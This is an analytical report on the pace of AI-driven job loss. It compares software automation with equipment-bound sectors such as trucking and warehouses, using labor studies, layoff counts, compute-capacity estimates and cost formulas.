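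In 2026, economists at the Dallas Fed checked the payroll result against the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, they found the same decline, only among the young, and traced it to fewer people entering jobs from outside the workforce, for instance straight from college, rather than to layoffs. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that since the arrival of language models, the rates at which workers find and switch jobs have fallen more for those in highly exposed jobs than for others.

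### Studies that find no effect

Eckhardt and Goldschlag looked for signs of harm to workers in the same household survey up to the beginning of 2025, using five measures of exposure. Unemployment among the most exposed fifth of workers had risen by 0.30 percentage points since 2022, compared with 0.94 points among the least exposed. Exposed workers were no more likely than before to leave the labor force or to move to a less exposed occupation. On two of the five measures, unemployment rose among exposed workers relative to others, by 0.2 and 0.3 points, which Eckhardt and Goldschlag considered very small. They also stressed that exposed workers differ from others in education and pay, so even a clear gap would not have proved that AI was responsible.

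An unemployment rate by occupation also misses people trying to enter the occupation. The household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has applied for 50 programming jobs and never held one does not count as an unemployed programmer. A hiring freeze could therefore go on for years without raising the rate.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark, including software developers, customer support staff and office clerks, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved some time, but their earnings and hours did not change, and the estimates rule out average effects of more than a percent or two. This is strong evidence that AI had little effect in the first two years on people who already had jobs. It is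 weaker evidence about 2026, when the models are far more capable, and about people whom employers never hired.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (November 2026) used government data on workplaces through the first quarter of 2026 and also found that workplaces in more exposed industries had no larger job losses than others in their sector. Brynjolfsson and colleagues likewise found no fall in total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, where it grew by about 4 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, against 6 percent for all occupations in their data. The studies that find an effect on jobs and those that find none mostly measure different people, and both can be right if employers have hired fewer beginners and kept everyone else.

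### Layoffs

A sudden loss of jobs would appear first in layoffs. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. In November the figure was 20,992, or 28 percent of all announced cuts, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The total for January to November was 142,393, 160 percent more than in the same months of 2025.

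Cuts blamed on AI average about 13,000 a month, still less than 1 percent of all American layoffs. American employers lay off about 1.6 million people a month, or 1 percent of all employees, according to official figures reported in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In early November, the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefits was the lowest on record.

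The Challenger count can be too low or too high. It leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. But it may include layoffs by an employer that hired too many people in 2021 and prefers to tell investors that AI has made them unnecessary. Some firms also cut staff to pay for AI spending, whether or not AI can do the work. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports advice from Challenger and the labor-data firm Lightcast that a layoff plan should name the work that AI changes. A forecaster can check whether a layoff announcement does this.

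California's unemployment insurance claims are a better measure because they do not depend on what employers say. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) scored each claimant's last occupation for exposure to AI. People from highly exposed jobs filed 30.3 percent of claims in 2023–2025, compared with 27.8 percent in 2017–2019. Claims from exposed workers showed no statistically significant statewide rise through May 2026, but they did rise, and stayed high, among college graduates, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries. Claims also jumped after layoffs that companies had plausibly linked to AI, so the method can pick up such losses.

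The rise in Bay Area claims looks like the local job losses that followed telephone cutovers, which also did not show up in national figures. Hyman and colleagues caution that technology firms were reversing their pandemic hiring in the same years, but that explanation weakens the longer claims stay high. Separations fell in the payroll data, but this need not contradict the rise in claims. Separations include people who quit, so if fewer people quit because new jobs are scarce, layoffs can rise while total separations fall.

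### Freelancers and outsourced staff

A company that buys translations by the word or support by the call can cut its orders without dismissing anyone, paying severance or waiting for people to retire. If software automation causes sudden losses anywhere, freelancers and contractors should feel them first, and statistics on employees will mostly miss them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count only people on a payroll. *AI and the Labor Market*, a page from California's Employment Development Department (EDD), explains that the state's unemployment claims leave out the self-employed and gig workers. American statistics also miss the layoffs in Manila when an American firm ends a contract with a call center there.

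The evidence on freelancers is mixed. Some studies found falling jobs and earnings on online marketplaces, but *AI and the Two Margins of Work* cites a 2026 study by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork in which clients still paid people for tasks that AI could do. Projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours than comparable work, at similar hourly rates. Both companies have a commercial interest in that finding, and a marketplace's records cannot show which clients left because a chatbot now writes their copy, so there is no good count of the work that was lost.

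### Klarna and Procter & Gamble

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, has used all three ways of cutting work. In February 2024 it reported that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, which was two thirds of its customer service chats and equal to the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna bought most of its customer service from outsourcing firms, so any agents who lost their jobs were probably employed by those firms.

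Klarna's own staff fell 38 percent, from 5,527 at the end of 2022 to 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to the prospectus for its 2025 share sale. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, the chief executive, said that the company had largely stopped hiring and that 15 to 20 percent of its staff left each year anyway. Two years of departures at those rates, without replacement, would cut a workforce by 28 to 36 percent, so they could account for most of the decline.

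AI is a poor explanation for much of Klarna's job loss. The assistant started work only in early 2024, so it cannot have caused the cuts of 2023. Klarna had lost about $1 billion in 2022, had laid off about a tenth of its staff that year, and wanted to show investors a profit before it went public. Crediting AI for the cuts also suited its plans to sell shares. In 2025 Siemiatkowski acknowledged that cost-cutting had lowered service quality, and Klarna began recruiting human agents again. It could reverse course at little cost because it had rented the AI and scrapped no equipment.

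A monthly count of AI layoffs can hide how many come from a single company's multi-year plan. In November 2026, Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce, the people who run its factories and distribution, by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Consumer products makers announced 16,807 cuts that month, their highest total since at least 2012, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, recorded 15,790. The plan therefore probably accounts for most of the consumer-products total and a large part of the cuts that employers blamed on AI and automation.

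A cut of 20 to 30 percent spread evenly over four years is 5.4 to 8.5 percent a year. If people leave these jobs about as often as truck drivers leave theirs, Procter & Gamble could reach its target without dismissing anyone. It will also have to buy machines to automate a factory. The largest AI-related announcement of the autumn is therefore of a slow decline that depends on new equipment, but it appears in the statistics as a jump in a single month.

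### Attrition or sudden cuts

So far, attrition seems to set the pace of job loss. Employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew 2 percentage points less than average over 43 months, or about half a point a year. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, it is far below the layoff threshold of any normal occupation, and below the roughly 2.4 percent of workers who retire each year. Goldman's economists estimated in June 2026 that AI was reducing employment in the industries it affects by about 11,000 jobs a month, or about 130,000 a year, in a country with some 159 million employees.

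Employers could have cut jobs faster without waiting for machines to be retired, but they mostly did not, partly because few of them yet hand whole tasks to AI. Attrition absorbed the small cuts they did make. Forecasters should therefore not assume that cuts will stay this slow, as they could for trucks, because a better model or a cheaper way to connect it could speed up the cuts without any wait for new equipment.

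Attrition is also covering fewer job cuts, because exposed workers now switch jobs less often, as Ahn and Carollo found. If a support department's annual attrition falls from 30 to 15 percent, it can no longer cut a fifth of its jobs in one year without layoffs.

A recession would test the pattern, but the United States has not had one since ChatGPT appeared. Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found that automation does limited harm to workers in a healthy economy and more in a slowdown. American payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. An office that lays off support staff in a slump can rent AI to do their work before orders pick up, and it may never advertise the jobs again.

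## What limits the speed of software automation

Two things, rather than machine replacement, limit how fast office work can be automated. Each firm has to adapt an AI model to its own records and procedures, and somebody has to own enough chips to run it. Neither limit has a fixed pace, whereas carriers replace a ninth of their trucks each year.

### The last mile

Adapting a general AI system to a particular task at a particular firm is often called the last mile. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives the example of a small bakery with five bakers, who earn $48,000 each and spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients. A camera and a trained model could do this, but they would save only about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost.

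In 2024 Svanberg, Li and colleagues, in *Beyond AI Exposure*, estimated how common the bakery's problem was across American business. Earlier studies of "exposure" had asked whether AI could do a task, not whether a firm would save money by letting it. The researchers chose computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, because its costs were better understood than those of language models. They worked in four steps:

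1. They searched O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and found 414 tasks in non-farm businesses that computer vision could do, such as checking products for defects.
2. They surveyed people who knew the tasks about how accurate a worker has to be, and collected nine answers per task on average.
3. They estimated the cost of a system that reaches that accuracy, including training data, computing and engineers.
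4. They compared five years of that cost with five years of pay for the time workers spend on the task, for firms of every size.

The cost of engineers is the main obstacle for small firms because it does not depend on how many workers the system replaces. Svanberg and colleagues assumed $1,765,000 to build a system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. Over five years, at their discount rate of 5 percent, this comes to about $2.9 million. A bakery would need roughly 220 bakers for the savings on checking ingredients to cover the cost of the engineers alone.

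*Beyond AI Exposure* found that firms would save money by automating only 23 percent of the pay for vision tasks, or 0.4 percent of all pay in non-farm businesses. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could justify automating less than a tenth of its vision work. The engineering costs came from a single project, which was not a vision system, but the result did not depend heavily on them. No change to any one cost assumption raised the 23 percent share above 33 percent. Assuming free data, free computing and a small engineering team together raised it to 49 percent.

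Costs must fall a long way to make much more of the work worth automating, because each tenfold reduction adds only a limited share. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that half of vision work would be worth automating by 2026 if costs halved every year, but that less than half would be worth automating even by 2042 if costs fell by 10 percent a year.

### The comparison with ordinary job turnover

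Svanberg and colleagues concluded that job loss from computer vision would be substantial but gradual. American private employers eliminated an average of 11 percent of jobs a year between 2017 and 2019, while creating slightly more. If the cost of vision systems halved every year and every firm automated as soon as doing so saved money, the share of vision work lost, measured by pay, would peak at 6 to 8 percent a year after an initial shock. The researchers expected that shock to be larger because 23 percent of the work was already worth automating.

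The 11 percent is a poor benchmark for layoffs because it counts jobs that disappear when workplaces shrink or close, not people who leave an occupation voluntarily, and AI could add to it. A better comparison is between the share of an occupation's work that is automated and the share of its workers who leave each year. Vision tasks make up 2 to 30 percent of the work in occupations that have any, so an 8 percent loss of vision work is at most 2.4 percent of an occupation's work. Even if firms automated the first 23 percent of vision work in a single year, an occupation that lost the average share would lose no more than 7 percent of its work. Both figures are below the 10.5 percent of truck drivers who leave their occupation each year.

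Vision tasks are therefore too small a part of most jobs to cause many layoffs, however fast firms automate them. This does not hold for language models. If AI could do 80 percent of the work in an office occupation, automating 8 percent of that work in a year would cut 6.4 percent of the jobs. Many occupations also have lower attrition than trucking, so attrition would absorb less of the cut.

### Automating part of a task

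In the 2024 study, firms could choose between a person and an equally accurate machine. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), who include several of the same researchers, add the option of having AI do part of the task and a person finish it. They argue that this is often cheapest, because each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last.

They measure how much of the work the AI takes over by how much uncertainty it removes:

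r = (H − h) / (H − h\*)

Here H is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the image, h is the uncertainty that remains after the AI has looked, and h\* is the uncertainty the employer would tolerate from a worker. The ratio r cannot exceed 1. If an image could show any of ten equally likely things, H is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. Suppose h\* is 0.1 and h is 0.5. The AI then does 1.8/2.2, or about 82 percent, of the work.

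The share of labor a model replaces depends heavily on how many answers are possible. With two possible answers, a small model replaced 80 percent of the labor and a medium-sized one 91 percent. With 500, they replaced 35 and 75 percent. Airport security screeners, who look for a few kinds of object, could lose about 24 percent of their working time to vision systems, nearly all of it through full automation. Wildlife biologists, who have to distinguish more than 250 classes of animals and plants, could lose about 6 percent, all through partial automation. Both estimates assume that the firms in an industry share one system.

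When each firm builds its own system, Li and colleagues find that 10.8 percent of the pay for vision work is worth automating, 8.4 points through partial automation and 2.4 through full automation. That is less than half the 23 percent estimated in 2024, but the two studies model costs differently, so the lower figure does not mean that automation became less worthwhile.

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the lasting outcome rather than a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this only for firms that build their own systems. If one system served the whole economy, 99.6 percent of the pay would be worth automating, 95.8 percentage points of it through full automation. The effect on workers therefore depends mostly on how many firms can share a system.

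### What changes when firms rent a general model

A language model sold as a service is a shared system of this kind, so each customer pays only a fee for use and the cost of fitting the model to its own work. If F is the fixed cost over the life of the system, w the cost of one worker over the same period and v the AI fees for the same amount of work, a firm saves money when the number of workers it replaces, n, satisfies

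n > F / (w − v)

If a worker costs $70,000 a year and an AI service would do the same work for $10,000, the firm saves about $273,000 per worker over five years, discounted as before. With the $2.9 million system, it has to replace about 11 full-time workers to break even. If renting a general model cuts the fixed cost to $100,000 (an illustrative figure), the firm breaks even by replacing less than half of one worker's job. Small firms that could not have built their own system can then automate too.

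Svanberg and colleagues had already estimated that a single shared vision system for each task would make 88 percent of the pay worth automating, but they doubted that suppliers could reach that level soon. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find tumors in ultrasound images. Suppliers have to win customers one at a time, and many firms do not want to share their data. One manufacturer wanted software to identify its spare parts from customers' photographs, and no outside developer would have had pictures of those parts.

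They expected language models to do better than vision systems, because language skills carry over between tasks more easily and firms already hold large amounts of text. Three years of chatbot use have confirmed this. But an AI support agent still has to know the firm's products, see the customer's account and be allowed to issue a refund, and no model developer can arrange that in advance. Deployment therefore still has a fixed cost, though a smaller one than for vision systems.

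Falling AI prices reduce only part of the cost of a software automation project. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. If a project's cost is half computing and half staff time, and the price of computing halves every year, the project still costs 52 percent of the original amount after five years. Nearly all of that is staff time.

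*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) shows that, in theory, a small fall in the cost of AI can move a whole task from people to AI at once if a firm simply picks the cheapest worker, allowing for the risk of errors. A key result assumes that switching costs almost nothing. A firm that first has to spend $100,000 on the last mile will keep its people until the expected savings exceed that sum. Large firms reach that point before small ones, so the switches are spread over time, as the telephone cutovers were.

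### Reorganization and the productivity J-curve

Connecting a program to the customer database may take weeks. Changing who does what in the firm takes longer, and AT&T had to reorganize its billing, directories and telephone numbers before it could replace its operators. Such work produces what economists call intangible capital, which includes new procedures, trained staff and usable data. National statistics leave out most of it.

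Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), explain how this distorts the figures for a new technology. While firms are building intangible capital, they use staff and money to produce something that statisticians do not count, so measured productivity looks too low. Later the intangible capital helps to produce goods that statisticians do count, but it does not appear among the inputs, so productivity growth looks too high. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises like the letter J. In approximate form,

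true productivity growth = measured growth + a × (growth of intangible investment) − b × (growth of the intangible stock)

where a is intangible investment as a share of measured output and b is the share of output that the existing intangible capital produces.

If firms double their intangible investment in a year when that investment equals 2 percent of output, and the intangible stock earns 2 percent of income and grows by 10 percent, measured productivity growth is 1.8 percentage points too low. Some years later, when investment has levelled off and the stock earns 6 percent of income and is growing by 20 percent, measured growth is 1.2 points too high. "The Productivity J-Curve" applies this method to American spending on computer hardware and software, and finds that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than official figures showed.

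The J-curve also suggests when job losses will occur. During the reorganization, a firm needs its existing staff to serve customers and extra people to build the new system. It can cut jobs only once the system works, and it may then cut many within a few months. Several years of small job losses are therefore weak evidence that later losses will be small.

People can also use the J-curve theory to excuse a technology that never delivers, because productivity would be low at first whether or not the technology eventually raised it. A forecaster should therefore look for evidence of investment. Firms in the early part of a J-curve should be spending heavily on training, data and new procedures, while firms that have only bought chatbot subscriptions are probably not on the curve.

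### More code, but not many more releases

Coding is the clearest case so far of a task that sped up much more than the work around it. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match.

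A simple calculation, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law, shows how both numbers can be right. If coding takes a share c of the time needed for a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, the number of releases rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − c + c/2.8)

This equals 1.3 when c is 36 percent. The other 64 percent would go to deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and waiting for approval. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56 percent.

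The difference matters for job forecasts because a company that wanted the same amount of code as before would need 64 percent fewer coding hours, while one that wanted the same number of releases would need 23 percent fewer hours in total. The calculation is rough, since the 180 percent increase in code is the highest of the estimates and a team may put more into each release instead of releasing more often. It also assumes that reviewing and testing get no faster, though AI agents are starting to do that work.

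Faster coding should also make it cheaper to fit an AI system to a firm, because that is partly a programming job. If the fitting took 23 percent less time, the $1,765,000 cost that Svanberg and colleagues assumed would fall to about $1.4 million, still far too much for a bakery.

### Computing power as a capital stock

Software automation uses machines in data centers that many firms share. The stock that matters for its speed is inference capacity, the computing power available for running AI models rather than training them.

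Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates the stock of AI computing power from chip sales. It finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, after growing about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the increase in capacity for running AI agents at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) point out in *The Epoch Brief* that the newest chips gain more at running models than their raw speed suggests. Epoch AI expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow.

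When the stock of computing power grows this fast, its size barely depends on how often chips are replaced. If computing power has grown 2.6-fold in a year, 62 percent of it is less than a year old, compared with only a ninth of a truck fleet of constant size. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips from its totals, because there are too few old chips to make much difference. The service life of a chip would start to matter only if growth stopped.

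The speed of software automation is limited by how many new chips factories can make and how soon builders can connect them to power. High-bandwidth memory, which every leading AI chip needs, is currently one of the bottlenecks. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies count to measure use, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

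### How many workers could the chips replace?

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many chips could be supplied by the high-bandwidth memory projected to ship between 2025 and 2027, and how many agents each chip could run at once. An agent here is one session of a model, such as those behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, working without a break. With the best models, the chips could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figure was about 8 billion. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

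These totals assume the chips do nothing else, so the table adds further assumptions one at a time. Each row multiplies the one above it by a new factor, and all figures are in millions.

| Assumption | Best models, low estimate | Best models, high estimate | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that all the chips could run at once | 33 | 167 | 1,900 |
| Each agent works 168 hours a week and a person works 40 (× 4.2) | 140 | 700 | 8,000 |
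| Only 20 percent of the computing power does paid work for customers | 28 | 140 | 1,600 |
| Agents have work only half the time, because demand falls at night and on weekends | 14 | 70 | 800 |
| Half of what they produce is usable | 7 | 35 | 400 |
| An agent does in one hour what takes a person three | 21 | 105 | 1,200 |

Li and Bye use the 20 percent share in a cautious estimate of AI companies' revenue. The last three rows are illustrations, and a reader could defend very different values. The largest figure in the table is more than a thousand times the smallest. The choice of model causes the largest single jump, which matters because a cheap model may be good enough for sorting invoices but not for writing a contract.

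Even an uncertainty this large shifts the date at which computing power stops being a limit by years rather than decades. If capacity grows by a factor g each year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor x puts the date wrong by ln x / ln g years. When capacity grows 4.6 times a year, a tenfold error shifts the date by 18 months and a thousandfold error by four and a half years. When it grows 2.5 times a year, the same errors shift the date by two and a half years and seven and a half years. Epoch AI's uncertainty about chip sales, about 1.5 times in either direction, shifts it by only a few months.

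The lowest figure, 7 million, is also more than 50 times the 130,000 or so jobs a year that Goldman's economists attribute to AI. So although suppliers are short of computing power, the shortage is probably not what has kept AI job losses small. Leading AI companies do not use most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and the rest probably goes to smaller developers, image and video generation, recommendation systems and other work. OpenAI and Anthropic expanded faster than the industry in 2025, so the capacity available for the best models can grow faster than chip sales for a while.

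### What an agent costs next to a worker

Shortages raise prices, and heavy use of agents is already expensive. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. An American employee with a salary of $100,000 costs about $145,000 with benefits, so that much AI costs about the same as four such employees.

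The figure shows that an employer cannot assume AI labor is nearly free, although OpenAI does not pay its own list prices and its researchers use agents to do more research, not to replace themselves. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson found that the researchers' use was still growing at that pace. Twelve more doublings would bring the bill to almost $10 million a day for each researcher, so either growth has to slow or the price has to fall soon.

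Li and Bye's estimates give a rough price for an agent's labor. They calculate that if a fifth of the computing power earned revenue at current prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Dividing this by a fifth of the 140 million to 700 million worker equivalents gives $19,000 to $190,000 per worker equivalent. At the low end, an agent would cost about a fifth as much as a truck driver, and at the high end it would cost more than the employee with the $100,000 salary.

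An employer should compare the cost of finished tasks, not of hours. If each attempt costs a in computing and c in a person's time to check it, and a share p of attempts succeeds, a finished task costs

(a + c) / p

If an employee costs $145,000 a year, a three-hour task costs about $218. An AI agent costs $40 per attempt, and the employee needs half an hour, or about $36 of paid time, to check each result. If half of the attempts succeed, a finished task costs about $152, and the employer saves money. If only a third succeed, it costs about $228, and it is cheaper for the employee to do the work alone. A modest gain in reliability can therefore determine whether a category of work moves to AI, even when prices stay the same.

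If computing power stays scarce, suppliers will raise prices or ration it, and customers will use it first where each unit saves the most in wages. Answering a support question takes much less computing than running a programming agent for hours, so scarcity would probably delay the replacement of programmers more than that of support staff.

### Adjustment costs in the GATE model

A higher price encourages chipmakers to build more, but building faster costs more per chip. Factories pay overtime, data center builders outbid one another for electrical equipment, and new plants open before their staff are fully trained. Economists call these adjustment costs. In the standard textbook form, adding an amount I to a stock K costs

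I + (γ/2) × I²/K

where γ (gamma) measures how expensive haste is. With an illustrative γ of 0.5, purchases equal to a ninth of the stock, as in trucking, cost 3 percent more than the chips or trucks themselves. Growing the stock 2.6 times in a year adds 40 percent to the cost, and growing it 4.6 times adds 90 percent.

GATE, a model of the economic effects of AI that Epoch AI published in 2025 (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues), includes adjustment costs for investment. In GATE, AI can take over more tasks as developers use more computing power and better algorithms. The economy divides its output between consumption and investment, including investment in chips, and its computing power between training and running AI models. Investment depends on expected returns, so if AI can soon do a large share of all work, investment in the model is enormous early on.

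Without adjustment costs, the best plan in a model of this kind would be to build nearly all the useful chips at once, and AI would displace workers as soon as it could do their tasks. Adjustment costs spread the construction over several years, because each extra chip in a given year costs more than the one before. They limit the growth of computing power roughly as the replacement rate limits the turnover of trucks, but they make faster growth more expensive instead of setting a maximum speed, so investors who expect large enough profits can pay to build faster.

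The value of γ therefore has a large effect on how soon a model like GATE predicts job loss. It is hard to know because most of the evidence on adjustment costs comes from firms whose equipment grows by a few percent a year, not from an industry that more than doubles its output annually. Forecasters who use such a model should run it with several values. Adjustment costs on investment cover chips and buildings but not the work of reorganizing each firm. If that work limits automation more tightly, the model will predict job losses too early.

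## Which sectors are held back by equipment

Most work falls somewhere between long-haul trucking, which cannot change without new vehicles, and customer support, which needs no new machines at all. Three questions show where an occupation stands:

- Can software alone do the work, on equipment that the employer already has or can rent?
- If not, how long does the equipment last, and how much does it cost for each worker it replaces?
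- How fast do workers leave the occupation?

### Can software do the work alone?

In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) used a language model to judge whether, and how, current technology could take over a meaningful part of each of 18,797 work tasks in 124 economies. In high-income countries, about a quarter of the tasks that technology could take over depend on a machine that does physical work. Most of the rest involve following rules, processing information, making predictions or planning. The study counts tasks, not working hours, and relies on a model's judgment, though its scores for physical work in manufacturing match where factories have installed robots.

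Which sectors are held back by equipment also depends on the country. In low-income economies, 43 percent of task ratings change from automatable to not automatable when the model rates the task under local conditions instead of American ones. Likely reasons include a lack of machinery, digital records and connected systems. For example, a firm that keeps its accounts on paper has to buy computers before it can use an AI bookkeeper. The answers below are for the United States.

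The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) now sorts occupations by their exposure to AI. According to TechInformed, the BLS combined three measures of what AI could do with two based on how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Customer service representatives and web developers are among the 206 occupations in the highest group. The ranking is relative, so a high place does not mean software could do the whole job.

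### How long does the equipment last, and what does it cost?

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis lists average service lives for most types of equipment. Trucks in the trucking industry last 10 years, conveyors and other materials-handling equipment outside factories last 16, and most machinery in car plants lasts 14. The same kinds of machinery last 24 years in plants that make metal products and 27 in steel and other primary metals. A forecaster who applied the car plants' figure to all of manufacturing would expect old machines to be retired far too soon.

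BEA also lists depreciation rates, which are easy to mistake for replacement rates. A truck in the trucking industry loses 17.25 percent of its value a year, but it lasts ten years, so owners replace only about 10 percent of trucks a year. A forecast that used the depreciation rate would have driverless trucks spreading about 70 percent too fast.

Most of the service lives come from US Treasury studies done between the 1970s and the 1990s. BLS points out that technology has since shortened the lives of some equipment and lengthened the lives of other equipment. Warehouses, for example, can now use guided vehicles, which they can reroute as needs change, instead of fixed conveyors.

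Software also has a service life, which BEA puts at three years for packaged programs and five for custom ones, based on its staff's judgment. If firms add an AI agent only when they replace their customer database, and databases last five years, at most a fifth of those firms can switch each year. If adoption follows a logistic curve, going from 10 to 90 percent would then take at least five and a half years. Firms that can connect the agent to their old database do not have to wait.

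The cost per worker replaced depends on how many hours the machine runs:

cost per worker = installed cost / (workers replaced per shift × shifts per day)

If a robot costs $240,000 to install (an illustrative figure) and does the work of one person on each shift, it pays for itself in just over six years running one shift a day and in about two years running three. This assumes that each worker it replaces earns $38,220 a year, the median for warehouse and stockroom laborers, and leaves out benefits, repairs and electricity. The same robot can therefore be worth buying for a warehouse that works around the clock but not for a shop's stockroom.

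### How fast do workers leave?

In trucking, openings to replace people who leave equal 10.0 percent of average employment a year, as calculated earlier from Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures. The same method gives 12.4 percent for hand laborers and material movers, who load, pack, stock and fetch goods. BLS's *Hand Laborers and Material Movers* reports that they held 6.9 million jobs in 2025 and projects 904,200 openings a year until 2035. Growth accounts for about 28,900 of those openings, and the other 875,300 replace people who leave.

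The table applies the three questions to ten kinds of work. Rates marked "about" are rougher and are based on the BLS projections for 2024 to 2034. Most job numbers are for 2025, but the numbers for truck drivers, assemblers, software developers and home care aides are for 2024.

| Kind of work | US jobs | Can software alone do it? | Service life of the equipment (BEA) | Workers who leave the occupation each year |
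|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-truck driving, including long-haul | 2.2 million | No | 10 years | 10.0% |
| Ride-hailing | No reliable count | No | None given for cars | Not comparable, since drivers are contractors |
| Warehouse and stockroom work | 6.9 million | No | 16 years | 12.4% |
| Factory assembly | About 2 million | No | 14 years in car plants | About 10% |
| Ports | Spread over several occupations | No | 16 years | No separate figure |
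| Retail checkout | 3.1 million | Partly | 10 years | About 19% |
| Customer support | 2.7 million | Largely | 3 to 5 years, for software | About 13% |
| Programming | About 1.7 million | Largely | 3 to 5 years, for software | About 5% |
| Bookkeeping | 1.5 million | Largely | 3 to 5 years, for software | About 12% |
| Home care | About 4 million | No | No suitable machine in mass production | About 15% |

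For the rows that need equipment, service life and attrition together show how much work machines could take over without layoffs. Suppose that machines last L years, a share v of the remaining workers leaves each year and demand stays the same. From today, a fixed share a of all new machines needs no worker, so after L years machines have taken over that share of the work. The largest a that causes no layoffs along the way is

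a = vL / (vL + 1 − v)

This gives about 53 percent for truck driving, 61 percent for car-plant assembly, 69 percent for warehouse and stockroom work and 70 percent for checkouts. Checkouts and warehouses come out almost the same because tills wear out sooner than conveyors, but cashiers also leave much faster than warehouse workers. The formula uses national attrition, so a single site that changes all at once can still have layoffs, as the telephone exchanges did.

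Retail checkout shows how little the replacement rate may matter. Shops have been able to buy self-checkout machines since the 1990s, long enough to replace their tills at least twice, and there are still 3.1 million cashiers. BLS's *Occupations with the largest job declines* projects 2.9 million in 2035. Shops have kept people at the tills because of theft, because some customers need help, and because many shops are too small to spare a cashier.

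Programming is the least protected sector in the table. Its equipment does not slow the adoption of AI, and only about one programmer in 20 leaves the occupation each year, so about half of a 10 percent cut in programming jobs in one year would have to come from layoffs. But cheaper software may lead customers to order more of it. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts that computer and mathematical jobs will grow 7.3 percent by 2035.

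Customer support has more room to cut jobs. Employment of customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8 percent, in the year to May 2025, according to the Daily Herald. That is a fast decline, but well below the share of workers who leave the occupation each year, about 13 percent. BLS expects the occupation to lose only 141,800 jobs in the whole decade to 2035.

### Warehouses

Amazon is the furthest along in automating its warehouses. In 2012 it bought Kiva Systems, a maker of low, wheeled robots that carry whole shelves of goods to workers, who no longer have to walk the aisles. In mid-2025 Amazon announced it had deployed its millionth robot. Most of these robots move goods, while people still do much of the picking, because a robot that can grasp any of millions of different products is much harder to build.

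According to internal documents that the New York Times reported on in October 2025, Amazon's robotics team expected automation to let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people it would otherwise need in the United States by 2027. Amazon then had about 1.2 million American workers. By 2033, when Amazon expected to sell twice as many products, automation would let it avoid more than 600,000 hires. Amazon responded that the documents were incomplete and reflected one team's view, not its overall hiring strategy.

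If the plan works, Amazon will employ about as many people in 2033 as in 2025, instead of growing to 1.8 million, and it can do this without layoffs.

Amazon puts much of its new equipment in new buildings. As with robotaxis, growth lets it adopt new technology without waiting 16 years for its old conveyors to wear out. The New York Times described a warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, where Amazon employed a quarter fewer people than it would have without robots, and expected to employ about half as many once it added more. Amazon planned to copy the design at about 40 sites by the end of 2027.

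Amazon is also refitting old warehouses, which puts existing jobs at risk. It expected one in Stone Mountain, Georgia, with about 4,000 workers, to handle 10 percent more items with as many as 1,200 fewer people. That would be a cut of up to 30 percent, more than twice the share of workers who leave the occupation each year (12.4 percent).

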